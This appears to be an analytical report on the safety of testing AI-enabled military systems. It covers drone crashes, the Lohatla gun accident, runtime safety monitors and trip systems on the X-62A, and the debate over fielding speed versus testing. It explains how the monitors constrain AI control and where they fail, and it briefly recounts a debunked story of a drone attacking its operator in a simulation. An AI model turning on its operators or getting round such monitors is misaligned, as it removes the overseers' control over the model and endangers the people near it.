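The YFQ-42A counts as an AI-enabled system here because it can carry software that makes tactical decisions, but that software is separate from the autopilot. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* reports that in February 2026 the Air Force tested a common software standard by running a mission program from RTX Collins on the YFQ-42A and one from Shield AI on a competing aircraft built by Anduril. Anduril also switched between two mission programs in mid-air, which would be reckless if those programs also kept the aircraft stable.

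The president of General Atomics' aircraft company attributed the crash to a fault in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, Aviation Week, 2026). Autopilots have existed for a century without machine learning, and nothing in the published explanation suggests that this one learned its behavior from data. A wrong figure for weight sounds like an ordinary engineering error. On the public evidence, the aircraft's AI probably didn't cause the crash.

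A broader label would also be reasonable. A pilot who felt the nose rise too fast might have pushed it down again, so the lack of a crew may have contributed to the loss even if the software was conventional, though a pilot might not have had time to react.

The repair depends on whether the fault is in a calculation or a learned model. Engineers can correct a faulty calculation and then check it against aircraft whose weight and balance they have measured. Retraining a learned model would also have required regression tests.

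### Mishaps in Anduril's trials

Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software that coordinates them, had several mishaps in 2025. The table draws on Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and on Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Some of the company's explanations come from Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

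| Date | System | What happened | Cause given in these reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ghost X, a small helicopter drone | Spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany | Rotor fault, later fixed |
| May | Lattice software on Navy drone boats | More than a dozen boats stopped at sea | Software fault, later fixed |
| August | Fury, an uncrewed fighter | Engine damage before a planned test flight in California | Mechanical fault |
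| August | Interceptor drone | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon | None |
| November | Altius, a winged drone | Nosedived 8,000 feet after release from an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | None |
| November | Altius | Spiraled to the ground in a separate Air Force test | None |

No deaths have been reported in any of these incidents, but the soldiers at Hohenfels were close enough to be hit, and the Oregon fire covered an area larger than a dozen football fields.

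In the May trial, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, but they rejected their instructions and automatically idled. Personnel towed them ashore through the night, until nine the next morning. A boat that stops at sea becomes an unlit or drifting obstacle that other vessels can hit, as the July collision showed, although stopping is usually a sensible response when software gets an instruction it can't use. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration, according to the Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They also complained that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

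Anduril replied that events that combine many companies' systems are the right place for such faults to appear. That is a fair point about testing in general, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about the advice they got. The company's account of the Altius trials is also incomplete. It says that a software problem made a launch tube recoil dangerously and that engineers fixed it within two days, but this doesn't obviously explain why a drone released from an aircraft fell 8,000 feet.

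### The South African gun accident of 2007

The worst accident that people cite happened long before the current systems, during a training exercise rather than a test. On October 12, 2007, South African soldiers were firing eight 35-millimeter anti-aircraft guns at ground targets at the Lohatla training center. The guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart. The rightmost gun jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left until it pointed along the row, and fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. These details come from the defense minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

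In the guns' computerized mode, software kept the barrels within limits the crew had set. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrel in place. Lekota said the crews were using manual mode that day. Two days earlier, another battery had fired between 4,000 and 6,400 rounds from eight guns in the same exercise without trouble.

A military board of inquiry found a mechanical failure in the linkage between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, not the computer error that early press reports had suggested. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the board learned a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns turned out to have sheared pins. The police investigation also cleared the software, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

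Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defense artillery in the 1990s, didn't accept that this account was complete. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials at that time. The team had strung a rope between two steel poles to hold the gun, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of the gun. The board found no human negligence, but Young argued after its report that the guns had apparently lacked end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning beyond a safe arc, and that leaving them off was negligent.

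The sheared pins are strong evidence for a mechanical cause, and the use of manual mode makes a software cause less likely. But Young's point about end-stops doesn't depend on software. If a broken pin made the gun turn, missing end-stops could explain why it kept turning until it faced the other crews. Outsiders had little chance to check because the military initially withheld the board's finished report from the public, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008).

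The army withdrew the guns from service until the inquiry was complete. The board recommended inspecting them, redesigning them for safer handling and putting them through a new operational test before the army accepted them again.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

The accident rate cannot be calculated because no public source gives the number of tests. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril says that it runs thousands of tests a year and that the reported failures are a "tiny fraction" of them. Six mishaps would be a rate of 1 in 333 if there were 2,000 tests, or 1 in 1,500 if there were 9,000. If only a tenth of mishaps became public, six public mishaps in 2,000 tests would mean a true rate of 1 in 33.

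Many mishaps likely stay out of the news. Reporters learned of these from leaked videos, anonymous sources, internal military reports and an Instagram account run by an Army veteran. Accidents that fewer people saw, or that damaged only a cheap drone, probably never become public.

A system's failure rate also depends on whether testing is counted in hours, flights or tests. Anduril says one Army brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights, or about half an hour per flight. For faults that appear at takeoff, a rate per flight is more informative than a rate per hour, and a company can make its record look better by choosing the less informative one. A "test" might also mean anything from a five-minute bench check to a week at sea.

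Counting AI accidents by the labels in public databases would give too many of one kind and miss others altogether. The AI Incident Database's entry for the capsized towboat, *Incident 1561* (2026), is dated June 29, 2026, a year after the accident, and relies on a single news report. An automatically generated OECD entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), classes both Navy boat accidents as AI failures, although investigators traced the capsizing to a mistaken command. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) explains that a widely shared 2023 story of an Air Force drone turning on humans described a thought experiment, not an accident.

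It is also unknown whether testing AI-enabled systems is more dangerous than testing other equipment. The US Air Force lost a B-52 bomber from a radar test program in a deadly crash in 2026, according to Novelly (2026), in *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber*. The jet that crashed in April killed nobody, but it was uncrewed. A fair comparison would need the number of flights in each kind of program and the number of people near them.

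Where investigators or companies have explained what went wrong, the cause is usually a mechanical fault, an error in conventional software, or people not passing on what they knew, as when the gun manufacturer said nothing about the broken pin. No published explanation attributes a failure to a learned model misinterpreting its sensor data.

That doesn't mean learned models are safe to test. Several of these accidents happened during towing, takeoff or launch, before the system started the job it was built for. Replicator's managers weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, so a wrong decision about a target could not have killed anyone in those trials. If a detector mistakes a ferry for an attacker in an unarmed trial, the testers record a bad score and reporters don't hear about it.

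The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defense bill could include some of those mistakes. To calculate how often tests go wrong, the Pentagon would also have to record the tests in which nothing went wrong.

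## Does testing itself create safety risks, and can they be contained?

In 2025, a towboat captain was thrown into the water off California during a Navy test of a drone boat. Accidents like this support an argument that testing creates its own hazards, so requiring more tests could injure people instead of protecting them. Testers, an ethicist and disarmament researchers have contributed parts of this argument, though they mostly want safer testing rather than less of it.

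### Why a test can be dangerous

The Department of Defense says in the safety section of its guidebook on autonomous systems that testers may often have to run a system before anyone fully understands its hazards. To show that an uncrewed boat is safe, for example, they would have to show that it has no dangerous faults, which is much harder than showing that it has one. Without a trained sailor aboard, they also have one less layer of protection during testing. Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety the most critical challenge.

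The department warns that "fly-fix-fly" programs make this worse because engineers repair dangerous faults only after they have caused a failure. It says a "fail fast" culture also makes this worse because it can leave a system with hurried repairs that break at a critical moment.

Testers also have to seek out failures. Testing a boat in calm water at half speed will probably hurt nobody, but it won't show how rough the sea must be before the boat loses control. To find that out, testers have to send the boat into rougher and rougher water until it loses control.

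People have to work near the machine to tow it, launch it, refuel it and steer the target boats. The department says safety is harder to ensure when personnel or bystanders are nearby, and when supervisors are far away or see events late. The danger to people nearby is the best-supported part of the argument, since the capsized towboat and the drone that crash-landed near soldiers in Germany both endangered people during trials.

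UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations disarmament research institute, argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. This is a reason to doubt that careful planning can remove the danger. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one immediately affects the next. Chernobyl, two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig all failed despite careful design and backup systems.

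The paper is about weapons in general, but its description also fits a trial that combines several drone boats, a shore station and software from three companies. But "inevitable" means only that an accident will happen eventually, and doesn't give a rate. Testers can also loosen the coupling by running the boats slowly with a kilometer of empty water on every side, which a crew in combat usually can't do.

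### Software agents on live networks

Unlike a closed range, a live network has no boundary, and the people using it don't know that a test is going on. If testers connect a planning agent to a real logistics system, a mistaken order could send fuel to the wrong base. An agent with internet access can also reach computers outside the test, so one assigned to find weaknesses in a test network might attack someone else's server by mistake.

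Testers can prevent this kind of accident by running the agent on an isolated copy of the network, with invented accounts and no outside connection. But a copy goes out of date, and it has no real staff to answer the agent's messages. As a compromise, testers can let the agent read live data while a separate program blocks every order it tries to send. They then learn what the agent would have ordered, but not how people would have reacted.

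### Harm without an accident

A system that passes its tests may lead commanders to trust it in conditions that nobody tested. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this among the risks of poor evaluation, and also warns of systems that seem effective in tightly controlled early tests but fail in realistic ones. Good evidence, including Shaya's radar experiments, shows that scores can mislead. But investigators haven't publicly traced any of the accidents in the last section to overconfidence after a passed test. The best remedy is to state more carefully what a test covered, rather than test less.

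A trial may also reveal a system's abilities to a watching rival. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the US military has not disclosed who won the mock dogfights between a human pilot and the X-62A, a fighter that AI can fly. The military may have wanted to hide how good or bad the software was. A rival could plausibly learn enough from a trial to do harm, but this is still conjecture.

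Another government could also mistake a test for an attack. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) lists unintentional escalation among the dangers that safeguards should reduce, but it is discussing weapons in use. In January 1995, Russian officials briefly treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible nuclear attack, although Norway had announced the launch in advance. For AI trials, this danger is also conjecture. A government can reduce it by announcing trials and keeping them away from borders, but announcing them also lets rivals know when to watch.

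### Two replies

In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023), Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, responds to the false story about an Air Force drone that attacked its operator in a simulation. Wood argues that the purpose of a test is to find dangerous behavior, so even if the story had been true, the test would have succeeded by showing that the drone wasn't ready.

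Wood also argues that punishing developers for failures makes them hide faults instead of fixing them. In 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Engineers soon fixed the fault, but Wood imagines a manufacturer that knows about such a fault and keeps its aircraft away from the line, so that the fault stays hidden until a war. Such an incentive is plausible, especially for a company competing for a contract.

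This reply works for failures whose effects stay on the test range, but it doesn't justify injuring the crew of a passing fishing boat, who gain little from the discovery of the fault.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points out in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that testing an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human lives than testing a crewed one, although a failure can still be expensive or disrupt operations. CNAS therefore recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies to reflect this difference, which would make testing more efficient. For example, a range might not need to hold a drone to every rule meant to protect a pilot on board.

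That makes sense for the YFQ-42A, which crashed in the desert without hurting anyone, but less so for the drone boats off California, because the person in danger was on the towboat. Adapted rules would need to account for everyone the machine could harm, not just the people aboard. A range could then relax its rules for a drone over an empty desert and keep them strict during towing and launch.

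### Planning a safer trial

Both replies are more convincing if testers can keep failures away from people. Testers of the navy's patrol boat start this work before the boat moves.

The team first works out how the boat could cause harm. One method that the Department of Defense recommends is system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which people and components control which others. They then look for control actions that could be dangerous, and work out what might cause each one. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

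| How the action is unsafe | Example for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The operator fails to press stop when a swimmer is ahead |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A technician turns on self-steering while the boat is under tow |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator takes over after the boat is already too close to turn away |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The boat holds full throttle after finishing a turn |

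The example of the boat under tow resembles the accident that capsized the towboat. An analyst could have found that hazard without knowing anything about the software's learned parts.

A 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the department summarizes in its guidebook, applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but just before its flight tests, a team of experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. In some cases it was unclear when control passed between the human and the software. The maneuver intended to make that handover safe might have been dangerous.

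These results suggest that the mandatory checks had missed a lot, but they don't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The method doesn't calculate probabilities, and the quality of its results depends heavily on the analysts.

Weapons need further checks. Hall describes a joint safety review for any munition that the American services might use in joint operations. The review covers storage, handling and transport as well as use.

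### Running the trial in stages

The team then makes the trials harder one step at a time. The boat might first run alone at five knots, then at ten, then near an empty target boat, and only later near one with a crew. The team moves to the next step when the boat has behaved as predicted. The steps need to be small, because learned software that works at 20 knots may not work at 25.

Substitute vehicles reduce the damage from early mistakes. The Department of Defense notes that developers can test flight software on a foam hobby aircraft, which does much less harm in a crash than a jet. Simulated targets let the boat charge an attacker at full speed with nobody in its path.

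A geofence is a software boundary that makes the vehicle turn back or stop. If the geofence fails, a range officer can use a termination system to cut the engine, preferably over a separate radio link that still works if the main computer crashes.

People also need to stay well outside the fence, because a moving machine doesn't stop at once. Suppose a drone flies through the fence at 50 meters a second, one kilometer above the ground, and the range officer cuts its engine two seconds later. It travels 100 meters in those two seconds. If it then falls without gliding, and air resistance is ignored, it reaches the ground after

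√(2 × 1,000 ÷ 9.8) = 14 seconds

and travels about another 710 meters. The danger zone therefore extends more than 800 meters beyond the fence, and much further if the drone can glide. On a range five kilometers square, a margin of 800 meters on every side leaves less than half the area for flying.

Cutting the engine can also create a hazard, for example if the boat is in the path of a ferry, so the hazard analysis has to include the safeguards themselves.

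### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor can react faster than a range officer. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes one example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system for fighters. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until after a human pilot would have acted, so it seldom interferes with the mission. It uses no machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional means. The paper presents monitors as the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks that fly aircraft, until researchers can prove more about the networks themselves.

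That system takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes control gradually. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a set of limits and a backup maneuver that leads to safety. On the X-62A the backup was a level 180-degree turn. The monitor keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft started that turn immediately, and calculates

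safety margin = min(smallest margin to any limit during the turn, margin by which the aircraft completes the turn).

If the result is zero or more, the aircraft still has a safe way out. While the margin is large, the pilot has full control. As it shrinks, the monitor mixes the pilot's commands with those for the backup turn, raising the backup's share of control, *λ*, from 0 to as much as 1.

The prediction matters because a jet can't turn on the spot. A level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ* has a radius of

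*R* = *V*² ÷ (*g* × tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 meters a second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometers. A jet flying straight at a fence has to start turning at least that far away, so a monitor that waited for it to reach the fence would act far too late.

The monitor also works only if the vehicle has a safe maneuver available. The drone boat that capsized its towboat may not have had one, if its towline was shorter than the distance it had to keep from other objects. A safety rule that no maneuver can satisfy may make a vehicle more dangerous.

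### Testing the monitor in flight

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in five flights of the X-62A. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The monitor kept the jet between an 18,700-foot floor and a 22,700-foot ceiling, and turned it away from the geofence even while the pilot tried to bank toward it.

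The monitor was slightly less successful at limiting g-forces, the loads that a pilot feels in a hard turn. The jet exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the monitor capped the command without accounting for the delay in the aircraft's response. The team had chosen this method to keep the design simple. The result shows why testers should leave a margin between a monitor's limits and the dangerous ones.

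The monitor completed all 14 test points. If they had been a random sample, that would rule out only failure rates above 19 percent. The test points were harder than ordinary flying because the pilot was trying to make the monitor fail, but his attempts don't cover everything a neural network might do. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a related monitor with a neural network flying the aircraft, but only in simulation. In April 2026, the Air Force flight-tested safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to its *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The same program put an outside company's AI agent on the X-62A.

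The Department of Defense points out that monitors make a system more complicated, use computing power and need testing too. The safe boundary is hard to define when it depends on many conditions at once. A monitor can also share a fault with the system it protects. If it used the same wrong weight and center-of-gravity figures as the YFQ-42A's autopilot, it could predict a safe turn that the aircraft could not make.

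### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, shows how these safeguards work together when learned software flies a real fighter. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022, in a DARPA program. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes how the team built up to the dogfights. The AI flew defensive maneuvers first, then offensive ones in which it and a crewed F-16 approached each other nose to nose. They came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

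The safety pilots could turn the AI off independently but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that the AI followed all the training rules. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot who noticed a wrong turn at that point would have had very little time to react. The distance rules and the gradual build-up to such close passes therefore probably protected the crews more than the ability to turn the AI off did.

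The clean record is encouraging but short. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with the same software, the record would rule out only an emergency takeover rate above 13 percent per flight. But the software kept changing. Kohler's account is also hard to reconcile with one from Josh Wallin of CNAS, who described pilots shutting off DARPA's air combat program because of its novel maneuvers. Both accounts could be right if the shutdowns happened on flights other than the dogfights.

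The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which takes control from the AI when the aircraft reaches a set limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called its design key to faster testing. The team can fly an AI agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This partly solves the problem of retesting after every update, because evidence that the trip system works still applies when only the agent has changed. Evidence about how well the agent fights doesn't carry over in the same way.

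### From dogfights to real sensors

The early flights left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. It also calls the cost and time of using this one-of-a-kind aircraft prohibitive for a plan to field more than a thousand uncrewed fighters.

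Testers have since filled one of these gaps. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The AI had to cope with the noise and missing data of a real sensor. But intercepting a target on a test range is very different from fighting an enemy who is jamming the sensor.

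Testers also have more aircraft to work with. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of a group of standard F-16s fitted with conversion kits. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

A pilot aboard may save the aircraft, but could die if the attempt fails. An uncrewed prototype avoids that risk but has no one aboard to take over. Simulation, distance limits and the trip system are meant to make the first AI flights safe enough to carry a pilot.

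### What safeguards take out of a test

A hazard analysis for an earlier flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), shows how much safety precautions can narrow a trial. The plan was for a neural network to fly a wingman aircraft in formation with a lead aircraft. The team would plan every scenario in advance, script some of them, and run each one in simulation first. The two aircraft would stay far enough apart for a safety pilot to recover from a mistake. A human pilot would fly onto the range before the test began and off it after the test ended.

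These are sensible precautions for a first flight. But they exclude takeoff and landing, and the YFQ-42A crashed just after takeoff. They also exclude surprise, which is much of what an autonomous system has to handle in war.

Most safeguards involve a similar loss:

| Safeguard | What the trial may no longer show |
|---|---|
| Low speed and calm weather | Whether the system copes at its limits |
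| Substitute vehicle | Faults in how the software handles the intended vehicle |
| Simulated targets | Whether the sensors can find real ones |
| Safety pilot aboard | What the software would do in maneuvers that a pilot won't tolerate |
| Geofence with a wide margin | How the system behaves in a long chase |
| Runtime monitor | What would have happened without the intervention |

Testers can recover some of this information. Suppose the patrol boat completes 40 runs without a collision, but its runtime monitor intervenes in six of them (15 percent). A report of "no collisions in 40 runs" would hide those interventions. Testers should count each one as a failure of the steering software, then use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

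It also matters whether the safeguard will stay on the boat in service. If the monitor will be used in combat, a trial with it running is more realistic than one without it. A towing crew with a stop button won't be there in combat, so the team has to rely less on the crew as the evidence improves, which is why trials build up gradually instead of using every safeguard each time.

Safety restrictions permanently rule out some realistic tests. No test range will allow an armed boat to choose its own targets among real ferries, for example, so testers have to judge that behavior from unarmed trials and simulation.

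### Is it safer to skip the test?

Skipping a trial avoids the risks of running it, but people may then encounter any faults in the system during service. According to UNIDIR, insufficient testing is one possible cause of failure in autonomous weapons.

Suppose the patrol boat has a fault that makes it swerve toward another vessel in 1 encounter out of 100. In 299 trials, the fault has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the boat would swerve about three times on average. If the target boats are empty and the stop switch works, perhaps one swerve in 100 would hurt somebody, so the expected number of injuries on the range is 0.03.

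Now suppose the navy skips the trials and fields 100 boats, each of which meets ten vessels a day. The fleet would swerve at ferries and fishing boats about ten times a day. If one swerve in ten hurt somebody, the first injury would come after about a day. Even if the navy withdrew every boat at that point, one person would have been hurt. With the trials, the expected number is

0.03 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.08,

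where the second part allows for the 5 percent chance that the trials miss the fault.

The injury rates are assumptions, and the advantage of testing depends heavily on how well the navy contains its trials. If a third of the swerves on the range hurt somebody, the trials would do about as much harm as the untested fleet. The best response then would be to make the range safer, since skipping the trials would only move the danger to people who hadn't agreed to it.

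The public record contains too little data to replace these assumptions with measured rates. It does include one grim example of a fault in a weapon already in service, the South African gun that killed nine soldiers.

The comparison is closer for some systems. When soldiers launch a one-way attack drone toward a distant enemy position, most of the danger to their own side comes at the launch, and every test launch carries the same danger. Testers can reduce it by launching from a remote-controlled rail with nobody nearby, and civilians near the target still benefit from tests of the drone's aim. For the planning agent, the comparison is hardly close, because a trial on an isolated copy of the network could hardly injure anyone, whereas a bad plan could get soldiers killed.

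## How much testing should be required before a system is used?

A well-contained trial usually prevents more harm than it causes, but it also takes time. If a navy spends 75 days on 299 live runs, its harbor goes without the new patrol boats during that time. The harm from this delay depends mostly on whether the harbor is under attack.

Suppose that in wartime an attack comes once a month and kills four people on average, and that the boats would stop half the attacks. Each month of delay then adds two expected deaths. In peacetime, with one attack every ten years, a month of delay adds a sixtieth of an expected death. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a dangerous fault, which appears in 1 in 100 encounters and would kill three bystanders before the navy withdrew the boats. Without trials, the fault adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 expected deaths. If the fault exists, 40 trials have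 a 33 percent chance of exposing it, and 299 have a 95 percent chance.

| Trials before fielding | Delay | Expected deaths in war | Expected deaths in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 10 days | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 299 | 75 days | 5.0 | 0.07 |

With these invented numbers, the navy at war should send the boats out at once, and the navy at peace should run every trial. The wartime answer is right only if the untested boats can stop attackers. If the fault also made them miss attackers, sending them out early would save nobody.

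### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the wartime view in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He named test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't written into law. The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth said barriers in areas such as testing would now count as "operational risks".

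The best argument for this policy is that delaying a new system often means continuing to use a worse old one. If an approved planning agent produces unsound plans 5 percent of the time and its successor does so 2 percent of the time, each month spent testing the successor prolongs the use of the worse agent. Commercial models improve so quickly that a model could be obsolete by the time it passes a year-long test.

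But nobody can know the successor's 2 percent figure without testing that system. If officers can grade 20 plans a day, they can grade 600 in thirty days, and finding no failures would rule out failure rates above about 0.5 percent. They would then have to repeat the testing for the next model.

Delay also does less harm in peacetime than in a real war, even if a government acts as if the country were at war. For a system meant for a conflict that may never come, the peacetime column of the table is more accurate. A government that expects an attack within a year or two would be somewhere in between.

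Hegseth ordered officials to track deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. Error rates aren't on that list, although a good measure of mission effect would have to account for errors. Usage alone is a poor guide because people can rely heavily on a tool that is often wrong.

### Is war a better test than a range?

The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". Supporters can point to the large sample a war provides. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the department's targeting software and data platform had enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day US air campaign against Iran in 2026. A navy doing four live runs a day would need almost nine years to complete 13,000. If somebody had checked every target and found no mistakes, the record would rule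 out error rates above about 1 in 4,300.

War also brings engineers close to users. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technologists working beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, built dozens of apps during the campaign.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that combat exposed faults in an American drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. They stopped well before the two Altius crashes in US Air Force tests described earlier. Russian jamming is hard to reproduce on an American range, partly because strong jamming would disrupt civilian radio and navigation.

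The 1991 Gulf War showed that combat use can reveal a system's flaws, but that people may die before the flaws are fixed. Software in the Patriot missile defense system counted time in tenths of a second, which a binary computer can't store exactly. GAO found in 1992 that the resulting error reached about 0.34 seconds after 100 hours of continuous running. A Scud missile traveling at 1,676 meters a second covers about 570 meters in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The designers hadn't expected a battery to run for days without a restart. Israeli users noticed the drift within weeks, and the US Army wrote a correction. The correction reached the battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, the day after a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

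Wartime use revealed that fault quickly, but a test that kept the battery running for a week could also have revealed it, without the deaths.

Combat also produces poor records. The Army initially credited Patriot with stopping most of the Scuds it engaged. GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether the others had succeeded or failed. On a range, cameras and radars would have recorded each interception.

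The figures from Iran have the same weakness, because they are good evidence of speed but not of accuracy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1 percent of the campaign's 13,000 targets were wrong, there were 130 mistakes, and finding them would require images or witnesses on the ground. Targets that the software wrongly ignored would be even harder to count.

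War therefore provides good evidence about problems that users can see, such as crashes, jamming and awkward controls, but weaker evidence about mistakes that leave no record. Civilians also suffer part of the harm when a system fails in combat, which is a reason to supplement earlier testing with combat experience rather than replace it.

### The case for testing first

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), a paper in *Frontiers in Big Data* by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, makes an ethical argument for strict testing. It accepts that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people, but argues that the state must rigorously test each weapon and review its legality before deploying it. The state must also avoid developing weapons in ways that frighten other states into deploying theirs untested.

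The first duty exists partly because machine-learning software tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the radar and infrared experiments illustrated. The paper also argues that if an autonomous weapon opens fire in a crisis, the opposing state can't tell whether the weapon's commanders intended the attack, and may assume they did.

The second duty concerns the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations for its own defense make others feel less safe, so they arm too. AI may make this worse because a rival can count tanks in a satellite picture but can't see whether their targeting software has improved. If the rival also believes that whoever strikes first at machine speed will win, it has a reason to hurry.

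The paper directly challenges the case for speed because it treats the race as partly created by those taking part in it. It advises governments not to speak of an "AI arms race" or claim a decisive advantage. Hegseth's strategy uses that phrase and declares a goal of "Military AI Dominance".

How much this matters depends on whether rivals respond to such signals. The paper argues from the theory of the security dilemma and the experience of the Cold War, and doesn't show that any government has shortened its testing because of what another government said. China might hurry whatever American officials say. But the United States would lose very little by toning down its language, and only slightly more by publishing a general description of its test process. Sharing details of how to keep a system within safe limits is harder to justify because, as the paper concedes, it could help an adversary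 build better weapons.

The scholars accept that testers may have to tolerate some risk of failure and concentrate on making failures harmless. They also want testers to compare an AI weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job.

A more practical argument is that fielding a system too quickly can slow its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry call much of the Pentagon's removal of old barriers overdue, but they argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. The Ukrainian soldiers who gave up on the Altius fit that pattern, as do the pilots who switched off DARPA's air combat program. More testing might not have won over either group, since it might only have confirmed that the product was poor, but finding that out before buying would have saved time.

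### What has happened to independent oversight?

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational testing office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

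GAO reported on the results in June 2026. The office previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times had given a lower figure of 94 staff, including 82 civilians. GAO's count includes administrative staff, which may explain some of the difference.

The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in May 2025 and then removed 90. Some had been canceled or merged with others, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. If it added none, 83 remained, and the number of programs per civilian would still have risen from 1.6 to 2.8.

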